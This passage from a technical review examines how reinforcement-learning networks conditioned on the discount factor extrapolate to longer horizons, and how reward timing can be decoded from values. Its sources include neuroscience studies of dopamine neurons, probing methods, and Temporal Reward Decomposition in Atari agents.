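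In practice, the planner stops short of that. In the maze tasks, the discount is 0.999, but most plans consist of five parts with horizons of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps. For these plans, the formula's weights add up to 0.415, so a reward of 1 on every step would give a value of 415 instead of 1,000. This underestimate may do little harm when the planner only ranks plans, but it would matter if someone read the result as the value at γ = 0.999.

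### How the jumpy world model handles the horizon

One part of the network turns the discount γ into a long list of sine and cosine values. Farebrother and colleagues also give the model three numbers, γ, 1 − γ and log τ, where τ is the horizon in steps, and report that these make it more sensitive to the discount. The logarithm also limits how much the input grows at long horizons. Going from 250 steps to 1,000 raises log τ by only a quarter, from 5.5 to 6.9.

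The model samples a plausible future state by starting from random noise and moving it step by step, following a velocity learned through flow matching. The horizon-consistency loss links the velocities at different discounts using the three-part mixture from the earlier example, which had γ = 0.99 and a lower discount of 0.9. For any pair β < γ, the weights are 1 − γ on the next state, γ(1 − γ)/(1 − β) on the prediction at β, and γ(γ − β)/(1 − β) on the two-part prediction.

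When β equals γ, the last weight is zero and the loss becomes ordinary bootstrapping. Training draws γ uniformly between 0 and a maximum, then β uniformly between 0 and γ. In most pairs, β therefore has a very short horizon. When γ is 0.995, only about one draw in ten gives β a horizon above 10 steps. In the maze tasks, a quarter of each batch uses the consistency loss.

The tests used an ant-shaped robot in three mazes and a robot arm that moves up to four cubes, with five types of trained policy. To measure accuracy at γ = 0.995, a horizon of 200 steps, the researchers ran the policies 64 times for each of 256 random pairs of a starting state and a goal. They then compared 2,048 states from the real runs with 2,048 from the model using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average movement that would turn one set of points into the other. The table shows results for one type of policy.

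| Task | Distance without consistency loss | Distance with it | Planning success without | Planning success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 4.40 | 4.22 | 85% | 87% |
| Large maze | 5.12 | 4.67 | 53% | 61% |
| Giant maze | 7.29 | 5.25 | 1% | 2% |
| One cube | 1.43 | 1.33 | 55% | 66% |
| Two cubes | 1.86 | 1.71 | 57% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 1.80 | 1.71 | 72% | 67% |
| Four cubes | 2.13 | 2.05 | 56% | 60% |

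The distance fell in all 35 combinations of task and policy type, though often by only a few per cent. The largest fall was 28%, in the giant maze. The consistency loss clearly makes the model more accurate at this horizon. But the distance measures where the sampled states lie, so it doesn't show how much a value improves, which depends on where the rewards are.

The training settings give a maximum discount of 0.996, a horizon of 250 steps, so the results at 0.995 are within the trained range and are not evidence about extrapolation. However, the network gets little direct training at such long horizons. With γ drawn evenly from 0 to 0.996, only 0.6% of draws have horizons above 100 steps and 0.1% above 200. This may be why the consistency loss helps so much at 0.995.

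Farebrother and colleagues also show samples at γ = 0.998, a horizon of 500 steps, twice the longest in the training settings. With the consistency loss, fewer samples pass through the maze's walls, and the samples better cover the most distant places the robot reaches, which the model misses without the loss. This is the closest thing to a direct test beyond the trained range, but it consists of pictures from one task, with no measured error. The samples suggest that learning how horizons relate helps a model extrapolate, but they don't show how accurate a value at 500 steps would be.

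Better long-horizon predictions hardly improved planning. The average success rate across all tasks and policies rose by a relative 5%, and some task-policy combinations got worse. The researchers attribute the small gain to the planner mostly using horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where the model was already accurate enough to rank plans.

Composing policies helped far more. In the giant maze, the best type of policy succeeded 42% of the time when it acted alone and 79% of the time with planning. An agent can evidently pursue distant goals by combining predictions over moderate horizons, without an accurate value at a very long horizon.

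### Steps remaining and distance to a goal

Some networks take a horizon as input but do not use it as a discount. In *Temporal Difference Models*, Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) give the network a goal and the number of steps remaining. The network estimates how close the agent can get to the goal by the time no steps remain. The agent's distance from the goal at earlier steps does not affect this estimate.

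A network conditioned on a countdown of remaining steps learns each horizon from the one below it. The target for 20 remaining steps uses the network's estimate for 19, whose target uses the estimate for 18, and so on down to zero, where the distance to the goal is directly observable. One more round of training can therefore extend the longest horizon by one step. Discounted values can't be extended this way, because the target at γ = 0.999 uses the network's estimate at the same γ. Success with a countdown is therefore weak evidence of how a discount-conditioned network will behave outside its trained range.

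In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) use "horizon" to mean the distance to a goal. They ask whether a policy trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. They link this ability to planning invariance, meaning that the agent takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint. Such a policy can reach a distant goal by repeating what it learned on short trips, and they prove that this is possible under certain assumptions.

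A goal can be further away than any seen in training even if the discount is one the network was trained on. At γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 on arrival has a value of 0.37 from 100 steps away and 0.05 from 300 steps away. If no training goal was as far as 300 steps away, a network that predicts the second value correctly has generalised to a new distance. It may still be wrong about the goal 100 steps away at an untrained discount such as γ = 0.999. The policy can also reach the distant goal without an accurate value, as long as the network ranks the next actions correctly.

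When the only reward is a 1 at the goal and the arrival time is fixed, a network that has learned the distance to the goal can give the value at any discount. A single distance is not enough when the arrival time varies. For example, if the agent arrives after either 50 or 150 steps with equal probability, its value at γ = 0.99 is 0.413, which matches a fixed delay of 88 steps rather than the average of 100.

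## How large a timing error does a small value error cause?

The same value error can shift an estimated delay by half a step or by 50 steps, depending on how the timing readout uses the values. Four kinds of readout are in use or easy to build.

| Readout | What it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two values | Values at two discounts | One delay, exact for a single reward after a fixed delay |
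| Slope of log V against log γ | The value at one discount and its rate of change there | The average delay, with each reward weighted by its contribution to the value |
| Approximate inverse Laplace transform | Values at many discounts | A timeline of the expected reward at each delay |
| Trained decoder | Values at several discounts, plus training examples | Whatever the examples taught it to report, such as a delay |

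### A 5% error in one value

Suppose the only reward is a 1 after 100 steps. Its true value is 0.1326 at γ = 0.98 and 0.3660 at γ = 0.99, and the ratio readout gives

delay = ln(0.3660 / 0.1326) / ln(0.99 / 0.98) = 100 steps.

If the network's value at γ = 0.99 is 5% too high, the numerator rises by ln 1.05, or 0.049. The denominator is 0.0102, so the estimated delay rises by about 5 steps. With γ = 0.989 and γ = 0.99 instead, the denominator is 0.00101, and the same 5% error adds about 48 steps. If the value at the lower γ is 5% too high instead, the estimates fall by the same amounts, to 95 and 52 steps.

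This calculation doesn't depend on the true delay, so a 5% error shifts the estimate by about 5 steps whether the reward is 10 steps away or 300. Estimating the delay to within one step requires a ratio accurate to 1% for the first pair of discounts and to 0.1% for the second. The networks that Sherstan and colleagues tested on Atari were probably far less accurate than that, because their outputs only loosely tracked the differences between states.

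Moving the discounts further apart reduces the timing error only up to a point. With γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a 5% value error shifts the delay by just half a step, but for a reward after 100 steps the value at 0.9 is 0.00003, and a network is unlikely to predict such a small value to within 5%. If the errors at the two discounts are independent and equally large in absolute terms, the timing error is smallest when the lower value is about a third of the higher one. Choosing a good pair then requires a rough estimate of the delay, because the best discount to pair with 0.99 is 0.979 for a reward after 100 steps and 0.886 for a reward after 10 steps.

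A pair of discount factors that works well for one delay can give a large timing error at another. At γ = 0.98, an error of 0.0066 is 5% of the value of a reward 100 steps away. For a reward 300 steps away, the correct value is only 0.0023, and overestimating it by 0.0066 gives an estimated delay of 168 steps. Extrapolated values can cause even larger errors. For the reward 100 steps away, extending a straight line in τ gave a value of 4.57 at γ = 0.999, and comparing that with the value at γ = 0.99 would put the reward 279 steps away.

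### Errors that cancel

If both values are 5% too high, their ratio is unchanged and the delay is correct. If one is 5% too high and the other 5% too low, the delay is off by about 10 steps for γ = 0.98 and 0.99. The timing error therefore depends on both the size of the value errors and how they vary together across the two discounts. The table shows the standard deviation of the timing error when each value has a typical error of 5%.

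| Correlation between the two errors | γ = 0.98 and 0.99 | γ = 0.989 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 steps | 70 steps |
| 0.9 | 2.2 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.7 steps | 7 steps |

A discount-conditioned network uses the same weights at every discount and receives almost the same input at neighbouring discounts, so its errors at those discounts are probably highly correlated. The errors of two separately trained fixed-discount networks are probably less correlated. A conditioned network could therefore estimate values less accurately than fixed-discount networks but still estimate delays more accurately. Sherstan and colleagues measured the error at each horizon separately, so their results don't rule this out.

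Errors in the two values cancel only if they are proportional to the values. Adding 0.01 to both values in the example gives a delay of 95.5 steps, because 0.01 is 7.5% of the smaller value but 2.7% of the larger one.

Unfinished learning can produce a proportional error. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) analysed tables of values learned separately at each discount, where rewards are positive and always arrive at the same steps. At any point in training, each reward contributes its correctly discounted value multiplied by a factor that depends on the delay and the amount of training but not on γ. With one reward, the values at all discounts are too low by the same proportion, so their ratio gives the right delay long before the values are right. With several rewards, the later ones take longer to reach the estimate, so the estimated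 average delay is too short early in training.

This requires every discount to start from a similar baseline and learn at the same rate. A network that trains more on some horizons than on others may not meet that condition. If its value has reached 95% of the correct level at γ = 0.98 but only 80% at γ = 0.99, the reward that is 100 steps away appears to be 83 steps away.

### A good fit with a bad slope

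As the two discounts move together, the ratio readout becomes the slope readout:

delay = γ × V′(γ) / V(γ),

where V′(γ) is the rate at which the value changes with γ. Standard software can differentiate a network's output exactly, so this readout needs only one discount. But the exact slope of the output can be far from the slope of the true value.

Suppose the output is the true value plus a small ripple, ε sin(ωγ), where ε is the height of the ripple and ω its frequency. The value is never wrong by more than ε. The slope of the ripple is εω cos(ωγ), so the slope of the output can be wrong by up to εω. For the reward after 100 steps, read at γ = 0.99, a ripple with a height of 1% of the value has these effects:

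| Length of one full ripple in γ | Frequency ω | Largest error in the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 628 | 6 steps |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 62 steps |

All three ripples would be hard to see on a plot of value against γ. Their squared errors are also about equal, because squared error depends on a ripple's height and not its frequency. A small value error, even at every discount, is therefore weak evidence that the slope is accurate.

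A network that also receives τ can more easily produce fast ripples in γ. Around a horizon of 100 steps, a ripple that spans 20 steps in τ spans only about 0.002 in γ. If the ripple's height is 1% of the value, it can shift the delay by 31 steps.

A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, which causes a related problem when γ is the only discount input. Suppose one linear piece joins the exact values at γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99. The value between them is never more than 14% too high, but the slope readout falls from 172 steps just above 0.98 to 63 steps just below 0.99. With non-negative rewards, the true average delay can't fall as γ rises, so the fall is a sign of error. The ratio of the two end values still gives exactly 100 steps, so taking the slope over a wider interval can be more accurate than differentiating at a point.

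### A curve that is too smooth

A designer could suppress ripples by using a smaller network, penalising large weights or averaging several networks. Too much smoothing causes the opposite failure, in which separate rewards merge into one broad expectation. For example, two rewards of 1, after 50 and 150 steps, might appear as the same total spread evenly over every step from 14 to 186.

| γ | Horizon (steps) | Value of the two separate rewards | Value of the even spread | Difference |
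|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 46% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.412 | 0.422 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.2% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 1.2498 | 1.2499 | 0.005% |

At horizons of 100 steps or more, a network would have to be accurate to within about 0.2% to distinguish two sharp rewards from a steady trickle. The two cases are easier to tell apart at short horizons, where the values are small. The difference of 0.035 at γ = 0.95 is about the size of a 3% error at γ = 0.995, so training on unscaled squared error gives it little weight. A network that smooths out this difference can fit the values at long horizons almost perfectly and still fail to represent the gap between the rewards.

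The slope readout at a single discount can't show the gap either. At γ = 0.99, it gives an average delay of 77 steps for the two rewards, although neither arrives near that step. Separating the rewards requires knowing how the average delay changes with γ, which means taking another derivative, and each derivative amplifies the ripples further.

### Recovering the whole timeline

Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) use the fact that value as a function of the discount is a Laplace transform of the expected rewards (a z-transform in discrete time) in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. This transform is invertible, so exact values at every discount would determine the expected reward at every delay.

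For a finite list of discounts, the linear equations y = Fp relate the values y to the expected rewards p at each delay, where the row of F for discount γ contains 1, γ, γ², and so on. Rows for nearby discounts are nearly the same, as are columns for neighbouring delays, so the solution for p is very sensitive to errors in y.

A case with two unknowns shows how this happens. The true reward is again a 1 after 100 steps, but the decoder also allows for a reward after 101 steps. Exact values at γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 give the correct rewards, 1 and 0. If the value at 0.99 is 5% too high, the decoded rewards are −3.9 at step 100 and 5 at step 101. These rewards nearly cancel at both discounts, so a small error in one value can produce large errors in the rewards. An inverse with coarser time resolution amplifies noise less. If the decoder allows rewards only at steps 100 and 110, the same 5%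 error gives rewards of 0.53 and 0.57.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which favours small solutions. Tano and colleagues choose the p that minimises

‖Fp − y‖² + α²‖p‖²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They solve this with a singular value decomposition, which breaks F into separate patterns of reward over time. Each pattern has a singular value σ, which measures how strongly it affects the values. An exact inverse divides by σ, so for a pattern with σ = 0.001, it multiplies any error by 1,000. Regularisation shrinks each pattern's contribution by a factor of σ²/(α² + σ²). This hardly changes strong patterns, halves those with σ = α and almost removes the weakest. No error can then grow by more than a factor of 1/(2α).

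Tano and colleagues show the effect of regularisation using rewards of 1 after one step and after eight. With noise-free values and no regularisation (α = 0), their method recovers both rewards perfectly. With α = 0.0001, both become lower and wider, especially the later one, because the patterns describing long delays tend to be the weakest. A small bump late in a decoded timeline may therefore be a large reward that regularisation has shrunk. Values that differ only in their discount aren't enough to correct the height or the blur. A more elaborate version of the method, which also learns separate values for rewards above different sizes, can correct the height but not the blur.

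An α of 0.0001 is still a light penalty that lets an error of 0.001 in the values grow to as much as 5 in the decoded rewards, so it suits exact values much better than a trained network's output. Tano and colleagues also got better results by spacing the discounts evenly in 1/log γ. This is nearly the same as spacing them evenly in τ, since −1/ln γ is about 9.5 at a horizon of 10 steps and 99.5 at 100.

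Post's approximation, an older method, estimates the timeline from the k-th derivative of the transform. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) uses it to build a timeline whose blur grows in proportion to the delay. Multiplying all the delays in one of the paper's examples by four makes the predictions exactly four times as wide.

A higher k gives a sharper timeline. By Tiganj and colleagues' formula, the spread is about 1/√(k + 1) of the delay, or a third for k = 8 and a tenth for k = 99. But each derivative multiplies a ripple by its frequency, so taking k derivatives can turn a ripple of height ε and frequency ω into one of height εωᵏ. Tiganj and colleagues apply the method to a memory of past inputs, then use that memory to predict what comes next, so their resolution figures don't show how well it would work on learned values.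 Tano and colleagues found a decoder of this kind very sensitive to noise in learned values.

### Decoders that learn from examples

Tano and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, which slides one small set of weights along the list of values. It recovered the timeline reasonably well, but they had to smooth the values first, and the method loses both ends of the timeline. They found that the regularised inverse was more reliable and required less computation.

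Masset and colleagues used a small non-linear network with 32 hidden units as the decoder, partly because the linear inverse performs poorly when learning is incomplete. In one task, an agent moves along a track of 15 states and receives a reward of size 1 to 10 after 1 to 15 steps. The agent learns values at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and the decoder must recover the reward's timing from them, whatever its size. The researchers varied the learning rate and the number of updates between episodes. Without this variation, a sufficiently precise decoder could have memorised the exact value for each combination of size and delay, even from a single discount factor.

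In one variant, the learning rule mixed 10% of the average value across discounts into the value for each discount. The decoder still identified the correct step 82% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the track contained two rewards, five discounts gave more accurate timing than three.

Such a decoder can learn to tolerate the kinds of error in its training examples, but its accuracy may not carry over to a network that makes different kinds of error. It also always outputs one of 15 steps, so it produces a plausible delay even when the values are meaningless.

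### Timing decoded from dopamine neurons

Two studies published together in *Nature* in June 2025 decoded reward timing from dopamine neurons in mice. Many researchers think these neurons signal temporal-difference errors. In both studies, each neuron is a separate unit with its own discount, like a fixed-discount head. The studies therefore test whether noisy responses at many discounts contain timing information, but do not test a discount-conditioned network.

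Masset and colleagues taught eight mice that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, such as responding strongly enough to the odours. No reward arrives with the odour, and the mouse's expectation just beforehand is the same in every trial, so the temporal-difference error at that moment should reflect the discounted value of the coming reward. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to each neuron's responses to obtain its discount factor. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

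They then applied the regularised inverse, using steps of 100 milliseconds over 12 seconds. They set α to 2, near the point where the singular values became negligible. This setting multiplies any error in the responses by at most 0.25, but it blurs the timeline much more. They then set negative predictions to zero and rescaled the timeline to add up to 1. The result always looks like a forecast of one reward within 12 seconds, even when the input is meaningless, so the control tests are very important.

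The researchers estimated the discounts from half of the trials and decoded the responses from the other half, repeating this 200 times with different splits. They measured accuracy by the earth mover's distance between the decoded timeline and the true delay. At all four delays, the decoder was more accurate than a control that shuffled the neurons' identities. At the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds, it was also more accurate than a model that gave every neuron the average discount.

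A harder test used discounts estimated from a different task, in which the mice approached a reward along a virtual track. The two sets of discounts had a correlation of 0.45 across 43 neurons recorded in both tasks. Decoding the odour responses with the virtual-track discounts still beat the shuffled control at the three longer delays. This makes it less likely that the decoding worked only because of quirks in the fit to the odour task.

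Noise limited how precisely reward delays could be decoded. The researchers simulated neurons with random firing and 20 trials per delay, and decoded them about as accurately as the real ones. They conclude that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having too few neurons and trials. Long delays are especially hard to decode, because a neuron with the average discount factor gives a reward 9.375 seconds away only 0.4% of its full weight. Most of the timing information at that delay must come from the neurons with the highest discount factors.

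The other study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), decoded the timing and size of rewards from 450 milliseconds of neural activity after a cue. The decoded times correlated with the timing of the mice's anticipatory behaviour, which is a useful check because it does not depend on how well the decoder fits the neurons.

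Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes this work, describes the decoder as an inverted linear regression. Sousa repeated the decoding on random 70% subsets of the trials to see how much the timeline varied. Discount factors estimated from two separate halves of the trials agreed closely.

The data came from 43 neurons in six mice, recorded over 21 sessions, at most six at a time. Neurons recorded in different sessions share little noise, so their errors don't cancel the way one network's errors at neighbouring discounts might. The accuracy of these decoders is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a timing readout from a conditioned network would be, even if the value errors are equally large.

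The discounts are another source of error. According to the supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, five neurons had fitted discount factors clearly above 1, which would make later rewards worth more than earlier ones. Three of them had no trials with an immediate reward, so the researchers suspect that the fits included too few delays. Discounts also fell when the experimenters removed the longest delay (p = 0.04), though removing the shortest produced no clear rise (p = 0.3).

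If a neuron's discount fell from 0.56 to 0.50 per second and a decoder kept using 0.56, the decoder would overestimate the delay to a reward of known size by about 20%. A discount-conditioned network avoids this particular error because its user sets the discount exactly.

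## Whose expectation does a timing readout report?

A timing readout can be exactly right about when a reward will arrive and still say little about the agent. Suppose an agent presses a lever and receives a reward of 1 after 20 steps. A readout of "20 steps" could describe any of these:

- **The environment under the agent's policy.** The reward does arrive 20 steps after the press. This would be true even if the agent's network held no information about time.
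- **What another network can work out from the agent's features.** A network trained afterwards on the agent's internal activity can predict the delay.
- **What the agent's decision depends on.** If its internal estimate of the delay changed from 20 steps to 5, the agent would act differently.

People who say that an agent "expects a reward in 20 steps" usually mean the last of these, but it doesn't follow from the other two. At γ = 0.99, the agent may have learned only that pressing the lever is worth 0.82 and doing nothing is worth 0. Those values are enough for it to choose the lever, and an immediate reward of 0.82 would have produced the same value for pressing it.

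### Networks trained on a finished agent

The Atari Γ-nets of Sherstan and colleagues took their input from the frozen features of an already trained Rainbow agent. Nothing passes from the Γ-net back to the agent, so deleting the Γ-net would not change the agent's actions. Rainbow chooses actions using values at one fixed discount, and the values at all other horizons exist only in the Γ-net.

Suppose we freeze the agent, change the game so that every reward arrives 20 steps later, and train a new Γ-net on the same features. A reward that used to be 10 steps away is now 30 steps away, and the new Γ-net can learn values that imply 30. The readout has moved by 20 steps although nothing in the agent has changed.

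The original study set out to predict returns, so this is not a criticism of it. The problem arises only when someone treats the same predictions as the agent's own.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers who study language models call a network of this kind a probe. A probe is trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from another network's internal activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a probe's high accuracy reflects the network under study or the probe's own learning.

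Their test gives the probe a second, meaningless task. Each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the meaningless one selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

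| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

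By these standards, a five-layer Γ-net is a powerful probe. A useful control would be to train the same network on the features of an untrained agent. If it predicted returns equally well, the accuracy would come from information on the screen and the Γ-net's own training, not from anything the trained agent had learned.

Other researchers accept the need for controls but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a task unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the network's activity. This length reflects both how often the probe is right and how much effort it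 needs.

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show that the agent uses the timing information the probe decodes. An Atari agent's features probably include the positions of the ship, the aliens and the shots in flight, because the agent needs these to play. A probe can combine them into an arrival time whether or not the agent does. Decoders for dopamine neurons have the same limitation. Sousa and colleagues found that decoded times correlated with the mice's anticipatory behaviour. This is better evidence of use than decoding accuracy, but the timing of the reward could drive both the decoded times and the behaviour.

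### Learning the values during training

The obvious remedy is to condition the network on the discount while the agent is still learning. The values can then affect behaviour, but how much depends on the design.

| System | Effect of the values on the agent | Would changing one value alter the next action? |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-net on frozen features | None | No |
| Γ-net attached as an extra training task | Shapes the features that the agent also uses | No |
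| Meta-gradient agent of Xu and colleagues | The value at the current γ trains the policy | No, because a separate policy output picks the action |
| Ten value tables of Samiei and colleagues | A weighted blend of the tables picks the action | Yes, if the table has enough weight and the change is large enough |

While the meta-gradient agent's current γ is 0.99, it does not use its value at γ = 0.9, though that value may have helped train the policy earlier or may do so later. A timing readout that compares the values at 0.9 and 0.99 therefore includes one the agent is not currently using. The case that the values describe the agent is strongest for the blended tables, because every table with a positive weight contributes to the choice. But the agent uses the blend and never computes a delay from the differences between the tables.

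### A different policy at each discount

When a network has learned the value of the best policy at each discount, as the heads in *Q(γ_H)* do, two exact values can also give a delay that matches no behaviour.

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 3 after 50 steps, but not both. At γ = 0.9, the early reward is worth 0.349 and the late one 0.015, so the best policy takes the early one. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.904 and 1.815, so the best policy waits. The ratio readout then gives

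delay = ln(1.815 / 0.349) / ln(0.99 / 0.9) = 17 steps,

and a reward of about 2.2. No policy leads to a reward of 2.2 after 17 steps.

The best choice switches at γ ≈ 0.973. Two discounts above that, such as 0.98 and 0.99, correctly give 50 steps, and two below it give 10. If the agent acts at γ = 0.99, only the 50-step answer describes what it will do. The shape of the value curve does not reveal the switch, because with non-negative rewards the value of the best policy satisfies the same convexity rules as the value of a fixed policy.

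The γ-conditioned policy of Xu and colleagues can cause the same mismatch. The training targets for each γ, such as 0.9 or 0.99, came from the agent's behaviour when it was given that γ.

### Predicting each reward separately

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition, which avoids inferring times from values. It trains a network to output the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards. These outputs add up to the ordinary value of taking an action.

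In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. At γ = 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. These values are close, but the separate outputs are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down.

Write x₀, x₁, … for the outputs, with x_N covering everything from step N onwards. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R and reaches state s′, the targets are

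x₀(s, a) → R

xᵢ(s, a) → γ xᵢ₋₁(s′, a′) for i from 1 to N − 1

x_N(s, a) → γ [x_N₋₁(s′, a′) + x_N(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action with the largest total in s′. The loss is the average squared error over all outputs. A reward predicted to be 10 steps away should be 9 steps away after one step, so each output learns from the one before it. The first output learns from observed rewards alone, and only the last bootstraps from itself. The targets add up to the usual target, R plus γ times the value of the next state.

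All the outputs describe the same policy, because a′ is always the best action at the agent's single discount. This avoids the 17-step error. Computing the timing also requires no unstable inversion. At γ = 0.99, removing the discount from the fortieth output multiplies its error by only about 1.5.

The same outputs can supply values at shorter horizons that the network never trained on. One removes the original discount from each output, applies the new one and adds up the results. With 40 outputs and a steady reward, leaving out later rewards would make the value 1.5% too low at γ = 0.9 and 13% too low at γ = 0.95. The method helps little for discounts above 0.99, because the timing of the later rewards is unknown.

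Towers and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss, which compares only the total with its target. The separate outputs did not converge to the expected rewards. That loss is equally low for any split with the right total, so training a network to estimate value does not also train it to represent when the rewards arrive.

### The retrained Atari agents

The researchers used QDagger to retrain published Atari agents that had been trained with DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action. For each agent, a new network first learned for 1 million steps from the old agent's stored experience, then for 4 million steps from its own play. An extra loss kept its choices close to the old agent's, with a weight that depended on how their scores compared. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

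| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one random seed and networks that predict 25 steps ahead. Across three seeds and prediction lengths from 5 to 25 steps, the retrained agents approached the original scores, and predicting further ahead did not visibly lower performance. The decomposition therefore appears to do little harm to performance. But the retrained agent scored 13% higher in Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that it does not play exactly like the original.

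For their explanations, Towers and colleagues trained networks that predict 40 steps ahead. From one Space Invaders screen, the network predicted rewards every 8 to 9 steps. The first two predictions were sharp, at about steps 6 and 15. The third was spread over steps 23 and 24, and the fourth over steps 30 to 40. From one Breakout screen, the network predicted a reward about every 15 steps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the predicted rewards came about every three steps and stayed sharp until about step 25.

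The agent's choice also depends heavily on what comes after these 40 steps. For a steady reward at γ = 0.99, 67% of the value comes from rewards after step 40, and a single output combines them without showing when they arrive.

### Were the predicted times right?

Towers and colleagues compared the retrained agent's values with the original agent's and found them close. This comparison can't detect a timing error, because different timelines of predicted rewards can add up to the same value. They did not compare the predicted reward times with the actual ones.

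They also point out that the regular spacing makes sense because an agent can shoot aliens or break bricks only periodically. But a timeline shifted by four steps would be just as regular.

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a longer account of the method, adds that in videos of whole games the predicted rewards move like waves towards the present. This is encouraging, but the loss trains each prediction to move one step closer at every step, so successful training should produce such waves. A stronger check would follow each wave until it reaches the present and record whether the reward came. Another would run repeated simulations, as Sherstan and colleagues did for values, and count how often a reward arrives at each of the 40 steps.

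The width of the bumps is also hard to interpret. DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so in a game without negative rewards the expected reward at a step equals the probability of a reward. Towers and colleagues therefore read a wide, low bump as the agent's uncertainty about exactly when the reward will come. They attribute it partly to the random actions the agent takes 1% of the time. But the training targets assume the agent takes the best action at every later step, so future random actions shouldn't widen the predictions. The remaining explanations are randomness in the game and a network that blurs distant events. For some blurred predictions in Breakout and Seaquest, Towers and colleagues leave open whether more training would sharpen them.

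Some of the outputs may not be valid probabilities. The axis of one Ms. Pac-Man plot has labels up to 1.2, which suggests that at least one prediction exceeded the largest possible reward of 1.

In a follow-up, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use the timelines. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 34.9% of the time when they saw a plot of the next 40 rewards and a summary written by a language model, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 53.0% of the time when they saw videos of the agent's past behaviour in similar situations.

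Most of the timelines' advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. People's success with the timelines is therefore not yet evidence that the timelines were right. The low score isn't evidence that they were wrong either, because many participants found the plots hard to understand.

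### Are the predictions the agent's beliefs?

Towers argues that an agent implicitly computes beliefs about the future when it estimates value, and that the decomposition exposes them. The best support is the retrained agent's design. Its outputs add up to the values it uses to select actions, so raising one output enough changes what the agent does, whereas changing the output of a probe on a frozen agent does not.

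The predictions also differ sensibly between actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted reward came earlier if the agent fired immediately than if it waited, and the two timelines then converged. In River Raid, one expected reward was 0.2 if the agent moved right and 0.8 if it moved left. This difference helps explain why the agent moved left better than the total predicted reward for each action would.

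However, the agent uses only the sum of the outputs, so their order doesn't affect its decision. If the drone's outputs for going up were (3.26, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26), the predicted time would be different, but the drone would still go down. The method's central theorem proves that the expected total equals the sum of the expected rewards. This is true of the quantities themselves, but a network can estimate the total without computing the parts.

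The argument is weaker still for the original agent. Towers suggests that the retrained network can replace the original or explain it, because the two have similar values and scores, but also says that the decomposition can't be recovered from the original values and has to be learned separately. If the two agents play alike, an accurate timeline from the retrained network will also predict when the original agent's rewards arrive, but that doesn't show that the original network represented those times.

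Agreement with human expectations is not a reliable guide either. Towers and colleagues highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced each output. In one Breakout screen, the ball mattered most for the next reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead, which they took as confirmation. In a late-game screen, the ball mattered for the distant reward but not for the next one, and they could not explain why.

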